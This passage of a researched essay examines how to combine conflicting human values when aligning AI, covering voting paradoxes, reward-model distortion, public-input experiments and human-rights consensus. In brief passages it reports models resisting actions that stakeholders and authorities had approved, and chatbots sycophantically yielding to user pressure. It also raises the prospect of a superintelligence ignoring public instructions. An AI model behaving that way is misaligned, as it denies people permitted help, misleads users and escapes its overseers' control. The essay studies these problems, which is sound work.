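The raters also have a reason to lie. If the 55% pretend to rank the answers A, C, B, the averages become 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, so A wins. Suppose the 45% expect this and pretend to rank them C, B, A. C then wins with 1.45, and the system urges the woman not to choose assisted dying, although every rater would have preferred it to refer her to a doctor.

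A developer can at least find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. They used a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, without telling the model which raters had done which. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and only 53% for the mixture. The drop showed that something other than the answers was affecting the ratings.

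They then judged each answer by the bottom of its range. An ordinary reward model had scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts written to trick chatbots, and the more cautious method reduced this to 13%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. This helped because people wanted the system to be both helpful and harmless. If the raters were parties who disagreed about assisted dying, the same method would favour the answer that the fewest people strongly dislike, which is another way of combining their views and would itself need to be justified.

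### How far short of the best average?

Suppose the parties do agree on one aim, to make people as satisfied as possible on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how badly various training methods could fail at this. It defines a method's distortion as the highest achievable average satisfaction divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means people might end up half as satisfied, on average, as they could have been.

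In their model, each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and people pick the better of two answers more reliably when the difference is larger. The number β measures this reliability. If β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one more than 99% of the time. If the difference is only 0.1, she picks it about 62% of the time.

Imagine that a fifth of students are poorer and need an answer that mentions the grant. They value that version at 1 and every other version at 0. The remaining four-fifths value the grant version at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The poorer students choose the grant version almost every time, while the rest choose against it only 62% of the time because they don't care much. As a result, the grant version wins about half its comparisons, and so does every other version. Yet the grant version's average value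 to students is 0.20, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 average for any other version. If there are many versions and each student makes only one comparison, no method can discover from the data which version is best.

Gölz and colleagues proved that, in this situation, some distortion is unavoidable however many students take part. The exact minimum is

β/2 × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10. Standard preference training can do worse. For large β its distortion is at least about twice the minimum. Developers also usually keep the trained model close to the original one, and with that restriction the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This happens when the answers that people compare differ greatly from the answers that the original model tends to give. The reward model then fits the common comparisons well and misjudges the answers that the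 system actually has to choose between.

An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum. It looks for a mixture of answers that would win at least half its comparisons with any other mixture. But in the example with 55% and 45%, A beats both other answers, so this method would follow the bare majority and choose A every time. The method with the worse guarantee for average satisfaction would choose the compromise.

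These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that people are only half as satisfied with present chatbots as they could be. The results also assume that the parties want to maximise average satisfaction. A state that regards assisted dying as killing, for example, would not accept it just because the average user was pleased with a chatbot's answer about it.

### Claims that the task is impossible

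Reaching agreement also takes time and effort. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Aran Nayebi analyses a group of people and AI systems who exchange messages until they approximately agree, with high probability, on every objective in a list. He proves that the minimum amount of communication they need rises with the number of participants and the number of objectives. If either number is large enough, they can't avoid this communication through greater computing power or better reasoning. He concludes that encoding all human values in a system is infeasible, and that parties should concentrate on a few objectives.

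This result is strong because it applies even to participants who cooperate, but that also limits it. Nayebi's participants come to agree by sharing what they know, whereas two states may understand each other perfectly and still want opposite things. His theorem gives a reason to keep the list of shared objectives short, but it doesn't show how to choose those objectives when the parties have different priorities.

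*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when developers train each new model on the output of the last. In each round, the model's owner filters its outputs, and a new model learns from those that remain. The public then shares the outputs it likes, which go into the next round's data. If the owner and the public have some favourites in common, only those survive in the long run. If they have none in common, the owner's favourites survive because the owner filters first, and the public determines only which of them become most common.

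They then prove that when the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this kind can do all three of the following: keep some of what only the owner likes and some of what only the public likes, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same final result from any starting point. For a joint project, the theorem is a reason not to let one party filter the data before the others see it. But it covers only two factions with fixed preferences who select outputs according to the Bradley–Terry model, and it assumes that their original data shrink to a negligible share of the total. It doesn't cover a project that keeps adding fresh human writing. Falahati and colleagues suggest that the implications reach further than their model, which may be true, but their proof doesn't show it.

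The broadest claim is that nobody can fairly align a single system with several stakeholders. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, attribute it to *Unified AI alignment is impossible*, a manuscript by Henselmans, Libert and two colleagues. They report the claim in half a sentence, with no proof and no definition of "fair". Since the claim depends almost entirely on that definition, on this evidence it adds little to what Arrow had already shown. The Aithos Foundation, which published their work, goes further and calls a single universal value system "both impossible and undesirable", though mathematics could at most establish that it is impossible. *Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the related proposal of replacing universal moral alignment with methods that make disagreement visible instead of averaging it away.

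Libert and colleagues say that if every stakeholder prefers the same option and every relevant authority permits it, no paradox of the kind Amartya Sen discovered can arise. Sen, an economist and philosopher, published his paradox in 1970, and *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) recounts his example. Two people, Lewd and Prude, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather Prude had to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

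If each man may decide what he himself reads, Lewd reading the book ranks above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so the ranking is circular, even with only two people and no vote. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) explains that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give each of two people the final say over one private choice of their own.

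Sen's paradox arises only when people care what others do in private, as many people do about sex and death. A joint project would face the paradox if it promised each community control over its own affairs and also promised to follow any preference all the communities shared. It could avoid the paradox by ignoring preferences about other people's private lives, but a party that considers assisted dying to be killing would deny that it is private. *Single-crossing dominance* points out that Sen's condition makes little sense for public policy, since nobody should have personal control over part of a state's surveillance programme.

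Even if all parties agree on every word of their instructions, current AI models may not apply them consistently. Libert and colleagues tested nine recent models as agents in three simulated jobs, such as monitoring a factory for chemical leaks. In some versions, everyone concerned wanted the same action and the authorities had approved it, but some models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Mistral, still resisted it in at least one job. In versions where either choice was defensible, rewording the situation could change how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points.

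### Ways round the theorems

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order of each party's preferences, so the obvious way to avoid it is to also ask the parties how strong their preferences are. Suppose the 55% score A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, and the 45% score B at 10, C at 5 and A at 0. B wins with an average of 9.45, against 5.5 for A. If the 55% score B at only 1, A wins by 5.5 to 5.05. The rankings are the same in both cases, but the scores show whether B is an acceptable compromise.

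For this to work, one party's 10 must mean the same as another's, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Parties can also exaggerate. Giving everyone the same number of points to allocate would limit this, but a party that cares intensely about everything would call the limit unfair. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that comparisons alone can't always reveal which option has the highest average benefit, however many a developer collects. Gölz and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, because people who choose inconsistently between two answers probably don't mind much either way. This inconsistency limits the distortion in their model. If people always chose the answer they preferred, however slightly, the distortion of a Borda count would have no limit.

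A project could also use lotteries. In the cycle among the three states, it could give each answer a one-third chance, so each state would get its first choice a third of the time. If the rule draws one party at random and follows its first choice, no party can gain by lying about its preferences. But two women with the same illness could then get opposite answers. A lottery might be tolerable when the system makes many small decisions and each party wins some of them. It is much less attractive for a single decision about a superintelligence's permanent values, because a party that loses has no later draw to win, and a small faction that wants something terrible has a small chance of getting it.

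Limiting the options can remove the problem. If there are only two, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions and no party gains by lying. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles also can't occur with three or more options if the options lie on a single scale and each party likes an option less the further it is from that party's favourite. On a scale from permissive to restrictive, the order would be explain, refer, discourage. State 3 caused the cycle because it preferred both ends of this scale to the middle. If it had ranked the answers C, B, A, B would have beaten each of the others by two votes to one.

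Some disputes fit on such a scale, like the weight two societies give to family loyalty when they hire an accountant, but disputes about several things at once often don't. A party may care about the woman's freedom, the doctor's conscience and the example the system sets for other patients, and there may be no single scale that captures all three. Somebody also has to decide which options to leave out, and if the parties disagree about that, they still have a disagreement to resolve.

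The last solution is to accept an incomplete ranking. A project could rank one option above another only when every party agrees. In the example with 55% and 45%, everybody prefers B to C, so the project rules out C and leaves A and B unranked. In the cycle among the three states, the parties don't all agree on any pair, so the project can't rule anything out.

### When there is no common measure

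An incomplete ranking might also be more accurate. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some values, such as liberty and equality, are incommensurable, which means that there is no common measure for comparing them, not even an undiscovered one. He thought that some choices between them involve a real loss whichever option is chosen. If he was right, a system that gave every outcome a single score would misrepresent human values, even if it served only one person.

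But a system with an incomplete ranking still has to choose what to do. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) considers systems that keep a list of options, none of which is worse than another in every respect. Such a system can use weights to choose among them, but this assumes the common measure that Berlin denied. It can choose arbitrarily, but Spizzirri thinks it can then no longer be said to follow human values. Or it can ask a person every time, which is impractical for a system that makes millions of decisions.

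Spizzirri is right that the system has to choose, but an arbitrary choice from a good list is better than an arbitrary choice from all the options. If every party prefers B to C, the system can rule out C and toss a coin between A and B. Someone may have no common measure for comparing two good job offers but still be sure that either is better than unemployment. The system could also ask people about only the rare, high-stakes decisions and make the rest itself. It would need some way to recognise those decisions, and the parties might also disagree about which ones they are.

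He mainly objects to instructions that nobody can revise. He gives the example of an assistant that must get users' consent before it does anything important. As it becomes part of their lives, it learns to build emotional rapport, and they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant has followed the rule as written, but getting consent no longer protects people in the way the assistant's makers intended. No vote could have prevented this, because the voters had not yet seen the situation.

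A joint project would have to combine the parties' views repeatedly, as the world changed. A party that lost one vote would get another chance. But every party would also have more opportunities to manipulate the agenda, and early decisions might limit later ones.

### Which condition to give up

None of this shows that a small group would do better. Arrow's theorem applies to any group of two or more, whether a company's board, a panel of ethicists or all of humanity. Rule by a single dictator meets every condition of the theorem except the one that forbids dictatorship. But a dictator may also have several moral principles that rank his options differently, and if he can't weigh them on a common scale, his principles are in the same position as the three states. Nayebi's result does suggest that a larger group has to do more work to reach agreement.

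According to the objection from disagreement, aggregating conflicting values does not produce a result that all parties can accept. The theorems support a weaker claim, that no rule can guarantee such a result. The parties would have to decide which failure they mind least. If they want compromise, they might use a points system and take care over who chooses the options, since adding or removing an option can change the winner. If they are more worried about that kind of manipulation, they might vote on two options at a time and agree in advance how to resolve a cycle. Either choice favours some parties over others, so it is partly a moral decision, and the parties may disagree about it too.

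Some decisions about control are simpler because they have only two possible answers. A vote on whether to stop the system now, for example, can't produce a cycle, and nobody can gain by lying. If the options are to stop the system, retrain it or let it continue, the vote can go wrong in all the ways described above. The parties could therefore agree to settle emergencies by a yes-or-no vote, and discuss what to do next once the system has stopped. The mathematics doesn't show whether a party that loses such a vote will accept the result.

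## What happened when members of the public were asked to shape AI behaviour?

AI developers and university researchers have asked thousands of people how chatbots should behave, and have trained some models on the answers. A joint project to build a superintelligence would be far larger, but its organisers would also have to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the replies. We can see from these experiments what difference some of those decisions made.

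### A constitution from the public

Anthropic trained its early Claude models on a constitution, a list of principles that its staff compiled. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tried a list from the public instead. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in decisions about technology. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI.

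The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

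Software then sorted the participants into two groups, each made up of people who had voted similarly. For each statement, the researchers estimated the proportion of each group that agreed and multiplied the two proportions to get a "group-aware consensus" score. If 90% of both groups agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree, the score is 0.38, even if the first group is ten times as large. This rule gives each group something close to a veto, whereas the larger group would win every time under a majority vote.

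The lowest-scoring statement in the public constitution scored 0.723, which means that about 85% of each group agreed with it, if support was equal in both. Huang and colleagues set this cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's constitution, not to ensure a particular level of agreement. Anthropic's contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, to make the training more likely to work. The median statement scored 0.70, so many statements just missed the cut-off. If Anthropic's constitution had been shorter, the cut-off would have been higher and the public would have appeared more united.

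The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and had more principles about what a model should do than about what it should avoid. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability.

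Human raters found little difference between the models. The paper's text reports a barely significant advantage for the standard model on harmlessness, but the table labels the same score "harmfulness". Either way, the gap is equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons.

Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On political questions, however, the public model declined to give an opinion more often than the standard model. As a result, its answers matched the views of Americans across the political spectrum less well, by two or three percentage points. People can have strong opinions about abortion and still not want a chatbot to have any, so a model trained on the public's principles can resemble the public less.

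Participants voted on each principle separately, and the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between them. The researchers acknowledge that such trade-offs need much more human input. An AI system that screened job applicants for both the Valley and the Port would have the same problem. Huang and colleagues also could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

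### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) later reported a fuller study with more than 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third of them were in the United States, and all of them could read English.

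The participants, who did not read the Spec, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI chose prompts where the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion, and generated three of the four answers to reflect different views. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed with it most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreed mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

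The 80% figure measures agreement with one AI model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings, so it may have favoured popular answers where the Spec was vague. The company could have checked by showing people the rules and asking whether they accepted them.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns and tested which new wording would bring the Spec closer to participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the replies and drafted changes. The researcher inferred that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this preference. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt, and nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

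OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, lists the main outcomes:

- OpenAI adopted a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad audience about any politician, party or campaign, as long as the content doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics.
- It declined to allow more tailored political content, which many participants wanted, because of the risk of political targeting on a large scale.
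- It deferred a decision to allow erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants supported, until it had done more work on safeguards.

LLMBase gives a similar account of the last two. Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adults after all. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, reports that the chief executive defended the decision against a public backlash. The survey had found support for erotica among people who ranked individual answers, but OpenAI admits that those people had not weighed it against concerns such as the safety of children.

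OpenAI also had a reasonable case for declining tailored political content, because a participant who compares four answers can't see what would happen if thousands of campaigns used the same permission. Yet the company kept its existing policy where participants wanted a substantial change, and the change it adopted on political content only clarified an existing rule. OpenAI also says that public input is less likely to change rules that are higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The public therefore has the least influence over the highest rules, which include those meant to prevent catastrophes.

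None of the consultations described here, including OpenAI's work in 2026, gave the public binding power. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the spec and a broad group of staff approves the final version, while people outside the company can send feedback.

### What the summary leaves out

The same participants also rated what a good answer should contain, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. For each prompt, a participant rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add others. After cleaning, the data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The full version includes criteria that contradict one another. A "core" version keeps up to four criteria per prompt, chosen because they had high average ratings and seemed compatible.

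One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. In the full version of the criteria, one criterion is that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary, and another is that it should include the relevant Islamic context. Neither appears in the core version, so someone who read only that version would not know that people had disagreed about how to handle religion.

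Another prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion is to stay neutral and avoid expressing personal opinions. Another is to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These are supposed to be compatible, but a parent who believes that homosexuality is a sin is unlikely to consider the second neutral. Large majorities in some countries disapprove of homosexuality, so the criterion probably reflects the study's participants much better than it reflects humanity. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives in their sample.

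The full version keeps every criterion, but disagreement can still disappear when the researchers score answers. They add up the weights of the criteria an answer meets, where each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If eight people rate a criterion at 10 and eight rate it at −10, its weight is 0, the same as if all sixteen had been indifferent. A criterion that sixteen people rate at 5 has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, the same as one that a single participant added and rated at 10. Other participants never saw the added criteria, so they couldn't rate them down.

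Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the study. When two answers had different scores, a participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. But when the researchers averaged everyone's rankings into one, the scores matched the order of about 75% of pairs. Individual differences partly cancel out in an average, so a developer can report much better agreement with the public's average ranking than with individual people's rankings.

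The full and core versions predicted preferences about equally well. This doesn't rule out a loss from dropping the conflicts, because every answer in the test was either the crowd's favourite or a rewritten version of it. A person in the minority might have preferred an answer that wasn't on offer.

### A machine that drafts agreements

Researchers at Google DeepMind used AI to look for agreement between people. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, describes their system, the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through fair discussion. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. In small groups, they discussed political questions such as whether to lower the voting age.

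Each group member first wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might support, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings using a voting rule and showed the group the winners. Members then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together during the process. The revised statements also took account of the minority's objections. Repeating the process with a group chosen to be representative of the British population produced similar results.

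A better statement may not mean a better agreement. People who disagree about assisted dying could all endorse a sentence about treating the sick with compassion and still disagree about which of three answers the system should give the dying woman. The groups didn't have to put their statements into practice, so nobody found out whether they would still have agreed if they had. A joint project could still use such a machine to find out which parts of a dispute come from misunderstanding. The parties would need some assurance that whoever trained the machine had not influenced the wording of the statements, especially if one of the parties had supplied it.

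### Keeping the disagreement in the training data

Developers could also train a model on everyone's judgements without first settling who is right. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant read five answers that a model without safety filters had given to prompts related to gender, and rated qualities such as toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness on a five-point scale.

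Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, though any difference in ratings counted as disagreement, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". Some groups also differed consistently. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

The researchers then used five methods of handling the toxicity ratings to train seven small models, and compared how much each method reduced toxicity.

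| Treatment of the ratings | Average reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Use the average rating | 0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only cases where all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that inclusive methods make models safer. The second row of the table complicates this conclusion, because averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping them all. Averaging also hides disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 3.

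A likelier explanation is that majority voting ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose three people rate an answer's toxicity at 2, 2 and 5. The majority's rating is 2 but the average is 3, so the third person's strong reaction affects only the average. Unanimous ratings may have given poor results because only about one case in seven was unanimous, which probably left the models with much less to learn from.

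The method of combining ratings mattered more than whose ratings the researchers used. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while the gap between keeping every rating and using the majority vote was 0.084. A party to a consultation might therefore gain more by negotiating over how the organisers combine the answers than by negotiating for more seats.

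Ali and colleagues counted a method as better if it made the models less toxic, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Reducing toxicity is a sensible aim, but the researchers chose it, and they didn't ask the raters who had disagreed whether they liked the resulting models. A man who thought the original answers were harmless may have found the new models prim. The study therefore gives parties who share a goal a reason to keep dissenting ratings, but it doesn't show that the method satisfies parties with different goals.

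### How much agreement did they find?

Huang and colleagues' data suggest that Americans broadly agree about chatbots. The researchers measured how divided people were on each statement by subtracting the gap between the "agree" and "disagree" shares from 1. Before they filtered the statements for consensus, the median was 0.25, which corresponds to a vote of about 87% to 13% if nobody chose "pass". The constitution itself is not evidence of agreement, because the researchers had removed every statement on which the two groups differed much.

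However, many of the statements were easy to accept. Few people would vote against an AI that is respectful or gives clear answers. This objection applies less to OpenAI's 80% figure because OpenAI chose harder prompts, though they came from topics already in its own Spec. In all these studies, people could also express disagreement only if the choices allowed it. According to Ali and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied much less than the people's. If a developer asks people to choose among typical answers from such models, some of them will have to choose the least bad one.

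The participants may also have been more like the developers than most people are. Anthropic's study excluded people unfamiliar with AI, OpenAI's excluded people who couldn't read English, and PRISM, the earlier study of what people want from a chatbot, had much the same limitation. We can't tell how much these exclusions raised agreement, since nobody ran the same studies with the people who were left out. The criterion about same-sex relationships suggests that the exclusions mattered a great deal on some subjects.

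### When agreement is the fault

Organisers have good reasons to begin with common ground. A developer has to train the model on something, and a principle that nearly everyone accepts is easier to defend than one that half the public rejects. Group-aware consensus also protects a minority from having the majority's principles imposed on it. Where people disagree, OpenAI expects to rely partly on personalisation, and suggests that it could eventually offer several sets of defaults for people with different values. It has also found that its own staff can often reach consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. This is encouraging, since precise wording could have made agreement harder, but people who chose to work for the same company are likely to agree more easily than the public.

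Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that smoothing over disagreement is itself a failure. They are mainly concerned with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever is using them. Suppose a chatbot tells the dying woman that assisted dying is a reasonable choice and tells her brother that it is wrong. Its answers may represent a divided public quite accurately on average, but it has shown neither of them an opposing view.

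One group of researchers wants chatbots answering contested questions to admit that their view is one among several, point out where the user's view conflicts with others or with the evidence, and change position only for a reason. To test this, they wrote 198 short conversations in which a user asked for advice and then insisted on a stronger version of the same view without giving any new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73% of them, and independent coders judged only 18% of its changes of position to be principled. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, moved towards the user in 81%. Both models resisted best when the user's claim could be checked, and gave in most on personal and professional questions.

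This is a small study of models that are no longer the newest. The researchers wrote the conversations to put the models under pressure and told the coders to treat doubtful cases as capitulation, which may have made the models look worse. As they acknowledge, people also disagree about what counts as a good reason. A coder might see an appeal to scripture or to a community's traditions as mere pressure, while the user considers it the best reason there is.

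Their criticism also partly applies to public consultations. If organisers keep only the principles that everyone accepts, the model gets little guidance on disputed questions and may default to agreeing with each user. The participants still disagree, but the model's users can't see that. It would be better for organisers to publish the principles they drop as well as the ones they keep, as Hitzig and colleagues did with their full set of criteria.

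It is harder to say whether the model should always mention the disagreement. The dying woman may already know that some people regard her choice as killing, and may find it cruel to hear this from a machine when she has asked for practical help. Others would consider it a betrayal if the model didn't mention it. So the parties may also disagree about a rule that requires a model to raise disagreements.

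### From a chatbot to a superintelligence

Some of these findings should also apply to much more intelligent systems. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value off against another. If that is right, people would still need to make those choices, and the organisers of a consultation would still affect the result by choosing the questions and the cut-off.

But participants could read a chatbot's answer and judge it for themselves. They could not do this with a superintelligence's plan for the world economy if it ran to millions of pages or depended on science that no human understood. They would have to vote on general principles or trust other AI systems to summarise the plan. Agreement on general principles is the easiest to reach and the least informative.

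A bad rule for a chatbot is also fairly easy to fix. OpenAI could postpone erotica in August and announce it in October, and a user who disliked either decision could switch to a competitor. With a single superintelligence, people would have no competitor to switch to, and personalisation would not help with decisions that affect everyone. The higher stakes would also give participants, especially governments, more reason to lie about their preferences.

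A new rule also doesn't ensure new behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time and the more recent GPT-5.4 Thinking 87% of the time. OpenAI says a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. When a chatbot does this, somebody gets a bad answer, but a superintelligence might ignore the public's instructions altogether, however fairly the public had arrived at them.

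The experiments also dealt almost entirely with values. Participants said how a chatbot should talk about politics, sex and religion, but the organisers did not ask them who should be able to inspect the system, retrain it or switch it off. Huang and colleagues removed some statements as irrelevant, including "The AI should report illegal activity". This was reasonable because their chatbot could not report anything. A superintelligence could report every crime it detected, so the parties would have to decide whether it should, and to whom.

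## Can parties agree on rules without agreeing on morality?

A Catholic state and a secular one could probably agree that a superintelligence should report a planned bombing to the police, even if one believes that human life is sacred and the other wants to prevent suffering. Where parties want different things, they can sometimes trade concessions or live under separate rules, also without settling their moral disagreements first.

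### The same rule for different reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls called an agreement like the one about the bombing an overlapping consensus. Each party accepts the same principles for reasons found in its own religion or philosophy. This differs from a compromise in which everyone accepts something they think is slightly wrong. A Catholic who supports freedom of worship because God wants faith to be voluntary supports it wholeheartedly, and so does an atheist who supports it because nobody can prove which religion is true.

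Rawls was thinking about the basic principles of a state, but in the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that people often agree only about a particular case, which he called an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, a town council may vote to protect a wetland because one member loves birds, another fears floods and a third thinks God made it. They can vote the same way without agreeing on a theory of why nature matters. Sunstein also noticed the reverse, where people accept an abstract principle such as equality but disagree about what it requires.

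Both patterns appear in the history of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Its drafters came from very different traditions. In one story from the United Nations' *history of the declaration*, the Chinese delegate, Chang, suggested that UN staff spend a few months studying Confucianism. Hansa Mehta of India replaced "All men" with "All human beings" in the article that declares everyone free and equal from birth, according to Malay Mail (2023). The final text did not mention God.

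The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain gave the best-known description of the agreement. The Catholic Herald recounts his story that people with strongly opposed ideologies had drawn up a list of rights together and said "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why". Maritain believed that his own justification of human rights was the only sound one. He expected a rationalist to believe the same of her own justification, but saw no reason this should stop them from writing a list together.

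Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, describes Maritain's role in drafting the Declaration as marginal, though people often tell this story as if he had helped to write it. Maritain was more involved in a parallel inquiry by UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, so his remark is better evidence of what intellectuals could agree on than of how governments negotiated.

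The governments found it harder to agree. One committee spent 81 meetings on the draft and considered nearly 70 amendments, according to EBSCO's reference article. In the final vote, 48 of the UN's 58 members supported the Declaration and none opposed it. Yemen and Honduras were absent, and eight countries abstained. South Africa, which was introducing apartheid, objected to the provisions on racial discrimination. Saudi Arabia objected to equal rights for women and to the right to change one's religion. The Soviet Union, Ukraine, Belarus, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia were dissatisfied with how the text handled economic and social rights.

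These governments disagreed with some of the rules themselves, not only with the reasons for them. Abstaining carried little risk for them because the Declaration was not legally binding. But a state that abstained from a vote on a superintelligence's values would still be affected by what the superintelligence did.

More disputes appeared when governments tried to turn the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into law. In 1966 the UN adopted two treaties, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. The United States has ratified only the first, and China only the second. KBIA (2018), a public radio station in Missouri, reports that resistance to the Declaration's claim to apply in every culture has grown since 1948.

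Courts have also disagreed about what the rights mean. Article 3 of the Declaration gives everyone the right to "life, liberty and security of person", and later treaties and constitutions use similar words. Diane Pretty, a terminally ill British woman, argued that her right to life included a right to choose death, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected this in 2002. In 2015 Canada's Supreme Court decided that a ban on assisted dying violated the right to life, because it drove some people to kill themselves early, while they still could. If the parties agreed that a superintelligence should respect the right to life, they would still have to decide how it should respond to someone like Pretty.

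### Human rights for machines

Gabriel applied Rawls's idea to AI in 2020. He argued that even someone who discovered the true moral theory could not rely on evidence and reason to persuade everyone else, so building the theory into a powerful machine would mean imposing it on them. He therefore wanted researchers to look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse.

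He first considers giving each AI system the principles of justice that its society accepts. This would avoid a global negotiation, but some societies accept oppressive practices, and decent societies with different principles may still come into conflict. AI may also be hard to divide by country. Governments have tried to control the internet within their borders, for example, but its basic protocols still affect everyone who uses it.

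Human rights are his main candidate for a global consensus. Philosophers have defended them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian starting points, and efforts to enforce them have reduced state violence somewhat. But the rights with the widest support are mostly negative ones, such as the right not to be tortured, which rule out certain actions but don't specify what goals a system should pursue. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, would give a system more guidance but have less support. Human rights law also deals mainly with how states treat individuals, so someone would have to work out what it requires of a machine.

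Gabriel also looked for agreement in the AI ethics codes that companies, governments and other bodies had written. One review of 84 documents found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. He worried that these words might be "placeholders" that hide disagreement. For instance, two parties may both want AI to be fair, but one may mean that it should not discriminate and the other that everyone should share in the profits. Companies had written more of the codes than any other group, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation. He concluded that it might be premature to talk of an overlapping consensus about AI. A real one would have to span cultures, give concrete guidance, and keep people's support after they had seen the principles in practice.

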